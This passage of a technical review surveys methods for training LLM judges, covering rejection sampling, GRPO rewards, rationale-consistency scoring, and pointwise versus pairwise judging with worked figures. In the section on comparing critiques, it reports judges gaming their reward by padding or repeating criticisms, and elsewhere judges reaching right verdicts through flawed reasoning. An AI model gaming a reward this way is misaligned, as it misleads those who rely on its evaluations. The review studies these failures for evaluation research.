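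2. The current judge compares each pair in both orders. Its reasoning enters the training data only if it picks the expected winner both times. A judge that always favoured the first answer would never pass, and one that guessed would pass a quarter of the time.
3. SFT trains the judge to copy the surviving rationales and verdicts, and the new judge starts the next round.

The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge was right in two public tests.

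| Judge | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
| 11B model before training | 38.3 | 49.9 |
| After round 1 | 45.2 | 51.9 |
| After round 2 | 52.1 | 52.1 |
| After round 3 | 48.8 | 53.8 |
| After round 4 | 53.8 | 53.9 |
| Llama 90B | 53.9 | 61.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.6 | 72.1 |
| GPT-4o | 62.4 | 71.3 |

The trained judge matched two much stronger models on the first test but scored well below all three on the second. If each pair counts once, guessing would score about 50%, so the final judge is only slightly better than chance on either test. Its accuracy on general instructions in VL-RewardBench rose from 29.7% to 50.3%, ahead of all three larger models, but its accuracy on safety questions rose only from 31.7% to 32.9%, which Lin and colleagues attribute to the lack of harmful answers in the training pairs. They stopped training when scores on these same two tests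 levelled off, so the tests' labels influenced the result, if only through the choice of when to stop.

The datasets included correct answers to the short questions, so the researchers could compare majority voting with using those answers directly. They made a second set of pairs in which the winner had to match the correct answer. Surprisingly, the majority-vote pairs produced the better judge, by an average of 8.6% on visual reasoning and 9.5% on visual question answering.

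The majority-vote data did better partly because there was more of it. The judge agreed with the majority-vote winner more often, so more judgments survived the filter, and cutting the majority-vote data to the size of the other set reduced its lead. To explain the rest of the lead, Lin and colleagues suggest that a judge can pick the correct answer for bad reasons. This can happen with either kind of pair, but it may happen less with majority-vote pairs. If a model usually reaches an answer by itself, it probably has some grounds for preferring it, whereas a verdict for an answer it rarely reaches is more likely to be luck. The experiment did not test this explanation. Even if it is right, wrong labels still do harm, because majority voting trains the judge to prefer the wrong answer on any kind of question that the model usually gets wrong.

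### Inferring the reasons behind human ratings

Artificial pairs suit errors that a model can introduce on request. They are less useful for questions of taste, such as how engaging a story is, because the judge then has to learn the human ratings themselves.

In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025) started from existing human ratings of stories, essays, news summaries, translations and chatbot answers. They gave DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, the instructions the human raters had followed. It rated each item 16 times, and they kept the reasoning from the first attempt that matched the human rating. They then trained an 8B model to reproduce this reasoning and the rating.

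Their main measure was Kendall's tau, which, ties aside, is the share of item pairs that the judge and people rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. It is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over eight kinds of rating, it rose from 0.197 before training to 0.281 after. A model trained on the ratings alone reached 0.191. This comparison probably favours the inferred reasoning, because the ratings-only model learned all the tasks together instead of one at a time, and because it was built to reason before answering but the training taught it not to.

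Results differed sharply even within one dataset. When judging the complexity of short stories, tau rose from 0.177 to 0.463, but when judging how engaging they were, it fell from 0.275 to 0.048. Zhang and colleagues suspect they had too few good examples of engagement ratings.

Keeping only the reasoning that ends in the person's rating does little to show that the model reasoned as the person did. On a five-point scale, a model that rated at random would match the person's rating at least once in 16 attempts 97% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁶). The inferred reasoning can still be useful training text.

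The collected reasoning can also be used without any training. A model summarised it into more explicit rating instructions. The original guide to complexity described a 2 as "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements", and the new version added that those elements are "underdeveloped, fragmented, or disconnected". With the new instructions, the average tau of four large models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rose from 0.316 to 0.361. These models had already outperformed the trained 8B judge with the original instructions. A person can also check a page of instructions much faster than thousands of rationales.

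### Writing reasons to fit a verdict

Sampling judgments until one matches a known verdict can waste a lot of computing. In *GRAM-R²*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) instead trained a separate model to read an instruction, two answers and the label, then write a case for the labelled winner. They trained it on 40,500 comparisons with feedback written by people, then used it to write rationales for a million labelled comparisons that had none.

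For each comparison, this model writes several arguments, and a formula selects one:

score = −log P(argument given the answers and label) / log P(argument alone)

Log-probabilities are negative, so the score is too, and values closer to zero are better. As an invented example, suppose one argument is that answer B gives a wrong date. It might have a log-probability of −60 given the answers and −120 without them, for a score of −0.5. The remark that answer A is "clearer and more helpful" might have log-probabilities of −20 and −22, for a score of −0.91. The argument about the date scores better because it is likely for this pair and unlikely for most others, whereas the vague remark would fit almost any pair.

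After training a judge on the million comparisons, the researchers added pairs that had no labels. In each of three rounds, they ran the judge several times on a new batch of 500,000 pairs, took the majority choice for each pair and discarded choices with low confidence. The arguing model then wrote rationales for the remaining choices, and the researchers trained the judge again on everything collected so far.

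The resulting 8B judge scored 85.7% on RM-Bench and 81.0% on JudgeBench, two public tests of judges. A standard generative judge trained on the same labelled comparisons scored 79.2% and 76.9%. This comparison does not separate the effect of the added rationales from that of the unlabelled pairs. In a separate experiment that varied the amount of data, most of the improvement came from the first 1.5 million examples, so the last million unlabelled pairs added relatively little.

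A model assigned to argue for a verdict will do so as readily when the verdict is wrong as when it is right. The majority vote and confidence threshold remove verdicts on which the judge is inconsistent or unsure, but they keep errors that it makes consistently and confidently, so the judge then trains on persuasive arguments for its own mistakes.

Mahan and colleagues had less success with reasons written to fit a verdict. A judge trained to copy such reasons matched the DPO judge on pairs like those in its training data but scored below the untrained model on RewardBench. The researchers suspect the reasons differed too much from what the judge would have written itself. Rationales from GPT-4 caused a similar problem. The 8B judge trained to copy them scored 62.9% on data like its training data and 69.6% on RewardBench, but two more rounds of training on its own judgments raised these scores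 to 71.7% and 78.3%. Wang and colleagues may have avoided the problem because their data was much larger and more varied.

### Rewarding the right verdict

With reinforcement learning, developers don't need to collect good rationales. The judge writes a group of judgments, and each one receives a reward if its verdict matches the label. J1, an earlier judge, learned this way.

Suppose a judge trained with GRPO writes eight judgments of one pair, and six of them name the right winner. If a right verdict earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is √(0.75 × 0.25), or about 0.433. The advantages are:

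- for each right judgment, (1 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ +0.58
- for each wrong judgment, (0 − 0.75) / 0.433 ≈ −1.73

Training therefore discourages each wrong judgment more strongly than it reinforces each right one. If only one of the eight were right, its advantage would be about +2.65 and each wrong judgment's about −0.38. A rare success on a hard pair therefore has a strong effect, whereas in rejection sampling it would count the same as any other example to copy.

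Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Agentic Reasoning in LLM Judges via Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning*, used a variant of GRPO to train TIR-Judge, which can write and run short programs before giving its verdict. In one test case, the instruction was to write a letter entirely in capitals with at least 40 Os. An untrained 8B model, counting without a program, found 23 Os in the first response and 20 in the second, but still chose the second, partly because it supposedly had more. TIR-Judge ran a program that counted 58 and 60 and found that the second response broke the rule about capitals, so it chose the first.

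The judge was trained on about 26,000 preference examples, some labelled by people and others by using a program or a known solution to determine which answer was correct. It received no reward for a wrong verdict. For a correct verdict, it received 1 if its output followed the required format and its code ran without errors in at most three calls, and 0.1 otherwise. On questions of safety and general helpfulness, it could receive the full reward only if it ran no code, which discouraged it from writing pointless programs.

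The researchers compared two ways of preparing the judge. In Distill, a teacher model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote about 10,000 judgments with correct verdicts, and the judge learned to imitate them before reinforcement learning. In Zero, which had no teacher, the judge alternated between reinforcement learning and imitating the best of its own judgments, starting with reinforcement learning. When several of its judgments of a pair were correct, the researchers kept the shortest or the one with the fewest programs.

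The table shows accuracy on PPE Correctness, a test in which the better answer is the objectively correct one. "Single" means the judge scored each answer separately, and "pair" means it compared the two directly.

| Judge | 4B, single | 4B, pair | 8B, single | 8B, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, without code | 60.6 | 60.4 | 61.1 | 65.5 |
| Untrained, with code | 59.1 | 60.8 | 56.7 | 65.7 |
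| TIR-Judge-Distill | 65.9 | 71.3 | 71.0 | 73.0 |
| TIR-Judge-Zero | 69.8 | 76.3 | 70.3 | 75.7 |

Access to code helped only after the judges had learned to use it. Judges given the same training data but no code did worse on reasoning and instruction following, but slightly better on chat and safety.

The judge didn't need a teacher, but the evidence that it does better without one is mixed. In six tests by Xu and colleagues, the 4B Zero judge beat Distill on all six when scoring single answers and on four when comparing pairs. The 8B Zero judge beat Distill on only one test when scoring single answers and on three when comparing pairs. Zero also appears to have had more rounds of reinforcement learning, which could account for some of its wins. Rejection sampling without reinforcement learning brought only modest gains.

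### When every judgment is wrong

Neither approach requires people to write reasons, but both require a trustworthy verdict for every training example. If people cannot supply the verdict, it has to come from a program or from how the pair was made. Both approaches also have trouble with examples on which the judge never reaches that verdict.

If none of the judge's sampled verdicts on an example match the label, rejection sampling drops that example from the training data. It may return in a later round if the judge improves. Lin and colleagues kept 19% of their data with the untrained model and 43% by the fourth round. More than half of the pairs were still left out at that point, and the judge had learned mainly from cases it could already get right some of the time.

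When all eight judgments in a GRPO group are wrong, each earns a reward of 0. Every reward then equals the group mean, so the advantages are all zero and the judge learns nothing from the group. Xu and colleagues filter out these groups, as well as those in which every judgment is right. If a judge is right one time in ten on a given pair, all eight judgments will be wrong in 43% of groups. If it is right one time in a hundred, that rises to 92%. Sampling more judgments makes a rare correct one more likely to appear, but it doesn't help when the judge always makes the same mistake.

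Giving the model the right verdict, as Con-J's hints do, keeps hard examples in the data, but the model may make up an explanation to fit the verdict. To guard against this, Zhang and colleagues had a model explain a human rating it had been given, deleted every mention of the rating from the explanation, and kept the explanation only if another model could still work out the rating from it. Rating instructions based on these explanations improved agreement with people on all three tasks, but on two of them, instructions based on reasoning written before the verdict improved it more.

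When a judge never matches a human label, the label may reflect something the judge hasn't learned yet, or it may be a mistake, and the label alone isn't enough to tell which. A little more human effort would be most valuable for these labels. Zhang and colleagues propose that a model write several possible explanations of a person's rating and that the person pick the one closest to their own thinking, which would take much less work than writing an explanation from scratch.

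## Checking whether the judge's reasoning supports its verdict

Rejection sampling and reinforcement learning both check only the judge's verdict, so a lucky guess counts as much as a careful argument.

Luck matters most when there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a judge reasons soundly on 40% of pairs, always choosing the right answer there, and guesses on the other 60%. Half of the guesses, or 30% of all judgments, are right. Developers who keep the judgments with correct verdicts therefore keep 70% of the total, and 30/70, or about 43%, of those are unsound. If the judge instead chose among five equally likely ratings, only a fifth of the guesses would be right. Developers would keep 52% of the judgments, and 12/52, or about 23%, would be unsound.

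Requiring the right verdict in both orders, as Lin and colleagues did, lowers the unsound share from 43% to 27%. But bad reasoning is not always random. If the judge picked the longer answer on those 60% of pairs, and the longer answer was better 70% of the time, 51% of the kept judgments would be unsound, and swapping the order would remove none of them.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

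*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges reach the right verdict through flawed reasoning. The study used HelpSteer3, a collection of answer pairs for which people chose the better answer and explained why. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's critique with the human explanation. When the verdict was right, the critique was still flawed in 26% of cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro itself, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 44% for RM-R1, a 7B judge.

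One example compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. The judge called both factually correct and chose the first for its structure. The human annotator also chose the first, but because the second contained historical errors.

The mismatch was very rare on a set of 500 mathematics problems. These problems have many possible answers, so invalid reasoning seldom reaches the right one.

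The rates of flawed reasoning for judges may be overstated, because reasoning counts as flawed if it differs too much from the human critique. A judge that found a real fault the annotator had missed would count as flawed.

### Comparing the judge's critique with a person's

The same researchers turned this comparison into a reward, in a method they call RM-NLHF. A scoring model, GPT-5 mini, picks out the core arguments in both critiques and counts the matches. Precision is the share of the judge's arguments that match a human one, and recall is the share of the human arguments that the judge found. The two combine into a single score:

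F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The judge receives a reward of 0 for a wrong verdict, 1 for a right one, and 1 + λ for a right verdict with an F1 above 0.5, where λ is a bonus of at most 1. It receives −1 for output in the wrong format.

Suppose the annotator gave two core arguments and the judge gives three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4, so the judge gets no bonus. If it had given only the matching argument, F1 would have been 0.67 and it would have earned the bonus. The researchers penalize padding deliberately, because when they rewarded recall alone, the judge learned to produce an excessive number of criticisms. With F1, the judge learned after long training to repeat the same criticism, so they told the scoring model to give repetitive critiques a zero.

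The bonus also lets the judge learn from groups in which every verdict is right, which a reward for verdicts alone would waste.

Only 36,255 of the 164,062 training pairs had human critiques. A second model, MetaRM, learned from those pairs to predict the reward for the rest. Leaving out the bonus only for pairs without critiques was worse than using no bonus at all, which Wang and colleagues attribute to conflicting rewards.

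The measured gain in verdicts is modest. Over seven tests, the 7B judge averaged 63.4% with the critique reward and 61.6% without it. (The paper prints 64.8% for the first figure, but that is not the average of its seven scores.)

Another experiment tested the critiques more directly. Gemini 2.5 Pro was told to revise answers by changing only what a judge's critique called for. With critiques from the RM-NLHF judge, 68.4% of the revised mathematics answers and 87.2% of the revised programs were correct, compared with 67.0% and 82.3% with critiques from a judge trained on verdicts alone.

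### Matching reasons one by one

RM-NLHF gives the same bonus to every critique above its threshold. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, use a finer measure called rationale consistency. They had GPT-5 split the human explanations for 1,000 HelpSteer3 pairs into separate, specific reasons, three to seven per pair. A judge lists its own reasons, and a scoring model rates from 0 to 1 how well the matching reason in the judge's list covers each human reason. Each of the judge's reasons can match only one human reason. Rationale consistency is the average share of human reasons that the judge recovers.

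Of 19 leading models available by early 2026, the best scored only about 0.4. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini chose the human favourite about equally often, but o3-mini's rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. One pair consisted of two sets of adverts, limited to 100 characters, for a game called Tips. Both models and the annotators preferred the second set. o3 pointed out that the first set broke the limit and never named the game. o3-mini praised the second set's emoji and the heading describing the adverts as under 100 characters, but gave none of the annotators' four reasons.

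The paper calls this gap "deceptive alignment", a term that usually refers to an AI hiding its aims during training. The paper shows only that a judge's stated reasons differ from people's.

To train a judge, the researchers reward it with average precision, which depends on where the matching reasons come in its list:

rationale reward = (sum of the precision at each matching position) / (number of human reasons)

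final reward = rationale reward × outcome reward

Suppose humans gave four reasons and the judge's first and third reasons match two of them. Precision is 1 at the first position and 2/3 at the third, so the rationale reward is (1 + 2/3) / 4, or about 0.42. If the matching reasons came fourth and fifth instead, it would be (0.25 + 0.4) / 4, or about 0.16. The outcome reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The two rewards are multiplied, so a right verdict with no matching reasons earns 0, whereas in RM-NLHF it would still earn 1. The outcome reward is still necessary, because judges trained on the rationale reward alone gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasoning.

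The table shows rationale consistency before and after training, on the HelpSteer3 pairs and on 207 creative-writing pairs that other annotators had labelled.

| Judge | HelpSteer3 | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.251 | 0.239 |
| Trained on verdicts alone | 0.211 | 0.168 |
| Trained on verdicts and reasons | 0.372 | 0.253 |

Judges trained on verdicts alone earned nearly the same outcome reward during training as judges also given the rationale reward, but their reasons got worse. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the rationale reward, it fell to 0.05%. Part of that fall may come from how GPT-5 prepared the human reasons that the judges were rewarded for matching. Its prompt told it to keep only points about problems and errors, so praise was unlikely to earn that reward.

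Training with the combined reward also produced better verdicts on other tests than training on verdicts alone. A 14B judge scored 86.7% instead of 83.6% on RM-Bench and 79.1% instead of 70.0% on JudgeBench. A 30B judge scored 87.1% instead of 84.9% on RM-Bench and 82.0% instead of 75.7% on JudgeBench. But on creative writing, the trained judge's reasons were barely better than the untrained judge's.

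### Ranking rationales when every verdict is right

Both of these methods need people to explain their choices, as DeepfakeJudge's annotators did with their boxes and notes. Sun, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Justification*, need only the human choice. They treat a rationale as a "decision certificate", an argument that should hold up by itself, and have other models score it in three ways:

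- **Soundness** measures whether the claims are true of the answers and whether the conclusions follow. A conclusion can score no higher than its weakest premise.
- **Coverage** measures whether the rationale deals with what matters. GPT-4o-mini lists up to six important issues without seeing the rationale, and the score is the weighted share that the rationale's valid claims address.
- **Decision support** measures whether the verified findings are enough to justify the verdict.

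Decision support uses fixed weights for the criteria. For code and science questions, these are 0.40 for correctness, 0.25 for following instructions, 0.20 for completeness and 0.15 for clarity. When the rationale either settles a criterion or leaves it open, the calculation is:

margin = weight favouring the chosen answer − weight favouring the other − weight left open

decision support = (1 + margin) / 2

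Suppose a rationale shows that answer A is more correct and follows instructions better, and that the two answers are equally clear, but doesn't settle which is more complete. Its margin is 0.65 − 0.20 = 0.45, and its score is 0.725. A rationale that shows only that A is clearer has a margin of 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 and a score of 0.15, even if A is the better answer.

The overall quality score is the cube root of the product of the three scores, so a zero on any one makes it zero. To build training data, the researchers sample eight judgments of each pair. If some verdicts are right and some wrong, they use the best and worst judgments as the preferred and rejected examples for DPO, always ranking right verdicts above wrong ones. If all eight are right, they pair the highest-quality rationale with the lowest, provided the scores differ by more than 0.25. About 3,000 of the 8,000 training pairs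 came from these all-correct groups.

In one such group, the question was how many hours light takes to travel 7.15 × 10¹² metres. Answer A correctly gave 6.62 hours, while answer B gave about five minutes because of a conversion error. Two judgments chose A, so a filter that checked only verdicts would have kept both. One identified the error and scored 0.98. The other called B's five minutes "factually correct", preferred A partly for its presentation, and scored 0.49.

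Adding the all-correct pairs to training on verdicts raised an 8B Llama judge from 46.7% to 52.9% on RM-Bench and from 39.1% to 42.6% on JudgeBench, counting a pair as correct only if the judge got it right in both orders. Some of the gain could come from the extra training data these pairs presumably added. The rationales also improved when measured against the human reasons for HelpSteer3. Their average precision was 0.206 before training, 0.221 after training without the all-correct pairs, and 0.262 with them. The judge had never trained on those human reasons, so it was not simply imitating them.

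### Keeping reasons that predict the preference

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RationalRewards*, also start from human choices without explanations, in this case between AI-generated or AI-edited images. They treat the rationale as a hidden variable, something that lies behind the choice but that nobody recorded. Let x be the instruction and images, y the human preference and z the rationale. The probability of the preference is a sum over every possible rationale, which is impossible to compute, so they work with a lower bound on it:

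log P(y | x) ≥ E[log P(y | x, z)] − KL(q(z | x, y) ‖ P(z | x))

Here q is the distribution of rationales that a teacher model writes when it knows the preference, and P is the student that will become the judge. The first term is high when the teacher's rationales make the preference easy to predict. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far those rationales are from what the student would write without knowing the preference. Each part of the formula corresponds to a step in making the data:

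1. The teacher, a 32B Qwen model, sees the images and the human preference and writes a rationale with scores for each image.
2. The teacher then reads the rationale without the preference label and says which image it favours. If this matches the human choice, the rationale stays. About 72% do.
3. An 8B student learns to write the surviving rationales from the images and instruction alone.

The student predicted human choices better than a second student that had copied the teacher's ordinary judgments, by 4.7 to 17.3 percentage points on five sets of comparisons. Both students had the same amount of data, but human preferences guided only the first one's rationales. The result therefore does not separate the benefit of the filter from that of the human labels.

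The filter probably does little to keep out false reasons. In the paper's printed prompt for the second step, the teacher receives the instruction and the rationale but not the images. The rationale still contains the scores and a winner for each aspect, so the teacher can often read the preference from it. A rationale with an invented smudge on the losing image passes. An invented smudge on the winning image might get the rationale rejected, but only because it points to the wrong verdict. The filter tests whether a rationale agrees with the human choice, which is a much weaker test than DeCert's check of each claim against the answers. The paper has no separate measure of how accurate the surviving rationales are.

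### Errors in the scoring model

In all four methods, the model that scores the rationale is itself a judge and may be no more reliable than the one being trained. The researchers tested this in different ways, with mixed results.

RM-NLHF labelled 49 critiques by hand as correct or incorrect. When GPT-5 mini was asked directly whether each critique was correct, it matched these labels 49% of the time, no better than chance. When it instead compared each critique's core arguments with those in a human critique, it matched them 86% of the time. The same change raised Gemini 2.5 Pro from 73% to 92%. Judging critiques is therefore much easier with a human reference. With only 49 examples, though, GPT-5 mini's true accuracy with a reference could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%.

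*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* reports that two different scoring models gave almost identical rationale-consistency scores (R² = 0.98), so the ranking of judges does not depend on the choice between these two models. Both could still make the same mistakes, but they only have to match two statements of the same reason, which is easier than finding the reason.

Sun and colleagues had no reasons written by humans to compare with, so they planted flaws in 2,000 judgments and checked whether the quality score fell. It fell for 90% of the judgments with fabricated evidence and 92% of those with a reversed verdict, but for only 67% of those with key issues removed. It also fell for 17% to 21% of judgments after edits that should have been harmless, such as adding a true but irrelevant detail.

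The weakest part is the list of important issues. On 500 examples where people had identified the issues, GPT-4o-mini found only 29% of them, and 32% of the issues it listed matched a human one. The much more expensive GPT-4o found 30%. Some of the unmatched issues may be real ones that people overlooked, but a judge can score well on coverage while missing most of what people considered important.

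The human verdict limits the damage from these errors. In RM-NLHF, rationale consistency and DeCert, a mistaken scorer cannot make a wrong verdict rank above a right one. When both verdicts are right, it can still put a bad rationale above a good one, even though the scorer is meant to tell them apart.

### Acceptable reasons and actual causes

A rationale can be true, complete and convincing without having caused the verdict. For example, a judge might choose an answer because it is longer, then write a sound argument about factual errors that happen to be in the shorter one. A person reading the rationale would rightly accept it, but could not tell from it that the judge will choose badly when the longer answer is the one with the errors.

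All four methods select or reward rationales that pass a check. RM-NLHF and rationale consistency compare the rationales with human reasons, DeCert checks them as arguments, and RationalRewards checks that they support the human choice. None of these checks can show that the judge reached its verdict because of the rationale it wrote.

Sun and colleagues came closest to testing whether a judge's reasoning supports its verdict. They made a small edit to one answer that changed an important issue, then had the judge write a new rationale. The Llama judge updated its assessment of that issue in 64.5% of cases before training and 88.9% after. It repeated a claim that was no longer true in 34.0% of cases before training and 11.1% after. This is good evidence that the trained judge's reasons depend on the answers it is given, but it doesn't establish whether the verdict depends on the reasons.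 Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not show that rationales reflect the model's actual decision process.

*RationalRewards* assumes that the judge's verdict depends on its rationale, but doesn't test this. Its derivation splits the joint probability of a rationale z and a preference y into P(z | x) × P(y | x, z), and the paper takes this to mean that the judge uses the rationale to reach its preference. But any two variables can be split this way. The second factor still contains x, so a judge could ignore its rationale, decide from the images alone and still satisfy the equation.

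A direct test would change the judge's rationale and leave the answers alone. For example, if a judge correctly notes that answer B has a wrong date, researchers could replace that note with a statement that all of B's dates are correct, then let the judge continue to its verdict. If altering the main reasons given for a verdict rarely changed it, the judge probably didn't base the verdict on those reasons.

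## Pointwise and pairwise judging

Pointwise judges score one output at a time, while pairwise judges choose between two, and some can also declare a tie. The two kinds of judge differ in how much compute they need and in the mistakes they make.

Pointwise judging takes much less compute than pairwise judging for a large group of outputs. Scoring n outputs takes n calls to the judge, while comparing every pair takes n(n − 1)/2 calls, or n(n − 1) in both orders. For eight outputs, that means 8, 28 or 56 calls. Each pairwise call also contains two outputs, so over 56 calls the judge processes 14 times as much output as it does in pointwise scoring. A ninth output adds one pointwise call, or 16 pairwise calls in both orders.

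A knockout tournament finds a winner among eight outputs in only seven comparisons. But one wrong verdict can eliminate the best output, and the tournament doesn't fully rank the others.

### Ties and drifting scales

Pointwise judges often give the same score to outputs of different quality. If four answers with true qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 all get the same score, developers have to pick one at random, and its expected quality is about 0.74. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 scored answers to 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. It used only about 20 different scores, and 66.5% of the pairs of similar answers tied. Picking the highest-scoring of four answers improved on a random pick by only 21% as much as a perfect judge's pick would have.

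GPT-5 could tell many answers apart when it compared them directly, even though its separate scores were too coarse to show a difference. On 7,000 pairs, it tied 59.8% of the time when it scored the answers separately and 3.9% when it compared them. The share of the possible improvement achieved rose from 21.1% to 61.2%, though some easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer inflated these figures. On pairs where the scores tied but the reference labels ranked one answer higher, direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time.

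Developers can get finer scores by averaging several, or by using the model's probabilities instead of a number it writes. Feng and colleagues ask their judge whether a response is good and use the probability of "Yes" as the score.

Models may pick a winner in a direct comparison even when two responses are equally good. For *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025), Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues made pairs of responses that followed the same formatting instructions equally well but differed in style. When four open models scored each response separately, they gave equal scores to 85% to 93% of the pairs. When they compared the responses directly, they declared a tie on only 2% to 7%, although the prompt allowed ties. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar problem with GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their scores for two sets of answers differed by an average of only 0.19 and 0.36 points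 on a ten-point scale, but they still picked winners in direct comparisons, and often changed their choices when the comparisons were repeated.

Pointwise scores can also drift, because the judge applies its standard afresh in every call. This can change the ranking of answers to a prompt if the judge is generous to some and strict with others, but not if it is equally generous to all of them. A high correlation with reference scores across many prompts can hide these ranking errors. In Landesberg's experiment, the correlation was 0.47 over all answers but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variation in scores was between prompts, so GPT-5 raised the overall correlation by recognising which prompts had poor answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing among answers to the same prompt.

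### Position bias and cycles

A different weakness of pairwise judges is that the order of the outputs can change the verdict. On JudgeBench, an untrained 8B Llama model picked the right answer in 67.4% of pairs when the answers were in one order and 42.3% when they were swapped. The usual remedy is to ask the judge in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie. This doubles the number of judgments and brings back some of the ties that pairwise judging was meant to avoid.

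Verdicts on different pairs can also contradict each other. If a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, its verdicts form a cycle, and no ranking can agree with all three. Tripathi and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C in 10.8% of samples. The rate for the 70B model was 7.6%.

Full cycles may be much rarer than this. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six small judges on two collections of texts and found full cycles in 0.0% of groups of three. The most common inconsistency, in 4% to 29% of groups, was that a judge found A and B equal, and B and C equal, but not A and C. This can be reasonable, since two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one.

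People are inconsistent on hard pairs too, according to *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), which tested 20 graduate students. But different students judged the two orders of each pair, so some of that inconsistency was disagreement between students.

### Turning choices into a ranking

The simplest way to rank outputs from pairwise verdicts is to count wins. Suppose a judge compares three answers in both orders, making six comparisons. It prefers A to B both times and B to C both times, but its verdict on A and C changes with the order. A then has three wins, B two and C one, so the ranking is clear despite the contradictory verdict. If the judge instead compares each pair once and its verdicts form a cycle (A over B, B over C and C over A), all three answers tie with one win each.

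Win counts are misleading when some outputs have been compared with stronger opponents than others have. Developers can instead fit the Bradley-Terry formula by choosing the strengths that make the observed verdicts most likely. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) recommends using this with a round-robin, in which every model is compared with every other. *Who can we trust?* (2026) combines several judges and estimates how reliable each one's comparisons are.

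Brocai and Becker use the same formula to argue that many inconsistent verdicts do little harm. If two texts differ in strength by 0.1, the better one should win 52% of the time, and reversing a verdict changes its log-probability by only 0.1. If they differ by 3, the better one should win 95% of the time, and a reversal changes the log-probability by 3. Mistakes therefore affect the ranking much more when the texts are far apart in strength.

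The experiments supported this. The judges ranked 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand and 200 student essays by quality. Among the quarter of pairs that people rated furthest apart, how often a judge gave the same verdict in both orders correlated at 0.90 with how accurately it ranked the texts. Among the closest quarter, the correlation was only 0.25. On the school texts, the 4B model Gemma 3 kept its verdict on just 22% of pairs when their order changed, while GPT-5.4-nano kept its verdict on 78%. Their rankings correlated almost equally well with the human one, at 0.68 for Gemma 3 and 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano.

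These correlations come from only 12 combinations of judge and collection, and each ranking drew on many comparisons between texts of widely varying quality. Position bias probably does more harm when a judge chooses among eight answers that one generator wrote to one prompt, because most pairs are close in quality and there are few comparisons to average over.

### J1: both formats from the same pairs

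In *J1*, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained pointwise and pairwise judges on the same 22,000 synthetic pairs of answers, which makes the comparison unusually fair. Each pair had a known winner. For 17,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, a model wrote the losing answer to an altered version of the prompt, as in *Self-Taught Evaluators*. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the losing answer was a model's attempt that reached the wrong result.

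The pairwise judge learns through GRPO, with both orders of each pair in the same batch. It earns a reward of 1 for each correct verdict or, in a stricter version, only if it is correct in both orders. Penalising wrong verdicts or rewarding the right output format did not clearly help overall.

J1's pointwise judge reads the two answers in separate calls and gives each a score from 0 to 10, with up to one decimal place. During training, it gets a reward of 1 if the known winner has the higher score. It therefore gets the same reward for scores of 6.1 and 5.8 as for 9.5 and 2.0. This lets developers train a pointwise judge without target scores, using pairwise labels, which are easier to collect than ratings. But because only the order of the scores matters, a 7 from J1 has no fixed meaning, unlike a rating from DeepfakeJudge.

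In the table, "right" means that a pairwise judge chose the correct answer in both orders, or that a pointwise judge gave it the higher score. "Unsettled" means that the pairwise verdict changed with the order, or that the pointwise scores tied. The "half credit" columns, calculated from the published figures, count half of the unsettled cases as right, which is the expected result of deciding them at random.

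| Judge | PPE Correctness: right | Unsettled | Half credit | JudgeBench: right | Unsettled | Half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B pairwise, untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 | 52.3 | 32.3 | 37.4 | 51.0 |
| 8B pairwise, basic reward | 39.1 | 36.8 | 57.5 | 42.0 | 27.7 | 55.9 |
| 8B pairwise, stricter reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 58.3 | 45.4 | 26.0 | 58.4 |
| 8B pointwise, untrained | 42.9 | 25.1 | 55.5 | 46.3 | 26.9 | 59.8 |
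| 8B pointwise, trained | 53.8 | 9.4 | 58.5 | 57.7 | 8.0 | 61.7 |
| 70B pairwise, basic reward | 61.2 | 21.9 | 72.2 | 60.0 | 20.6 | 70.3 |
| 70B pointwise, trained | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 | 60.0 | 16.6 | 68.3 |

Whitehouse and colleagues conclude that the pointwise judge does better on the stricter measure, the share of pairs a judge gets right regardless of the order of the responses. But this measure puts pairwise judges at a disadvantage. A pairwise judge that guessed at random would be right in both orders only 25% of the time, while a pointwise judge that guessed and never tied would be right 50% of the time. When ties and verdicts that change with the order get half credit, the trained pointwise and pairwise judges score about the same on PPE Correctness at both 8B and 70B. On JudgeBench, which has only 350 pairs, the pointwise judge is ahead at 8B and behind at 70B.

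The stricter reward made the 8B pairwise judge more consistent. On PPE Correctness, the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses fell from 36.8% to 28.7%, but accuracy in any single order hardly changed.

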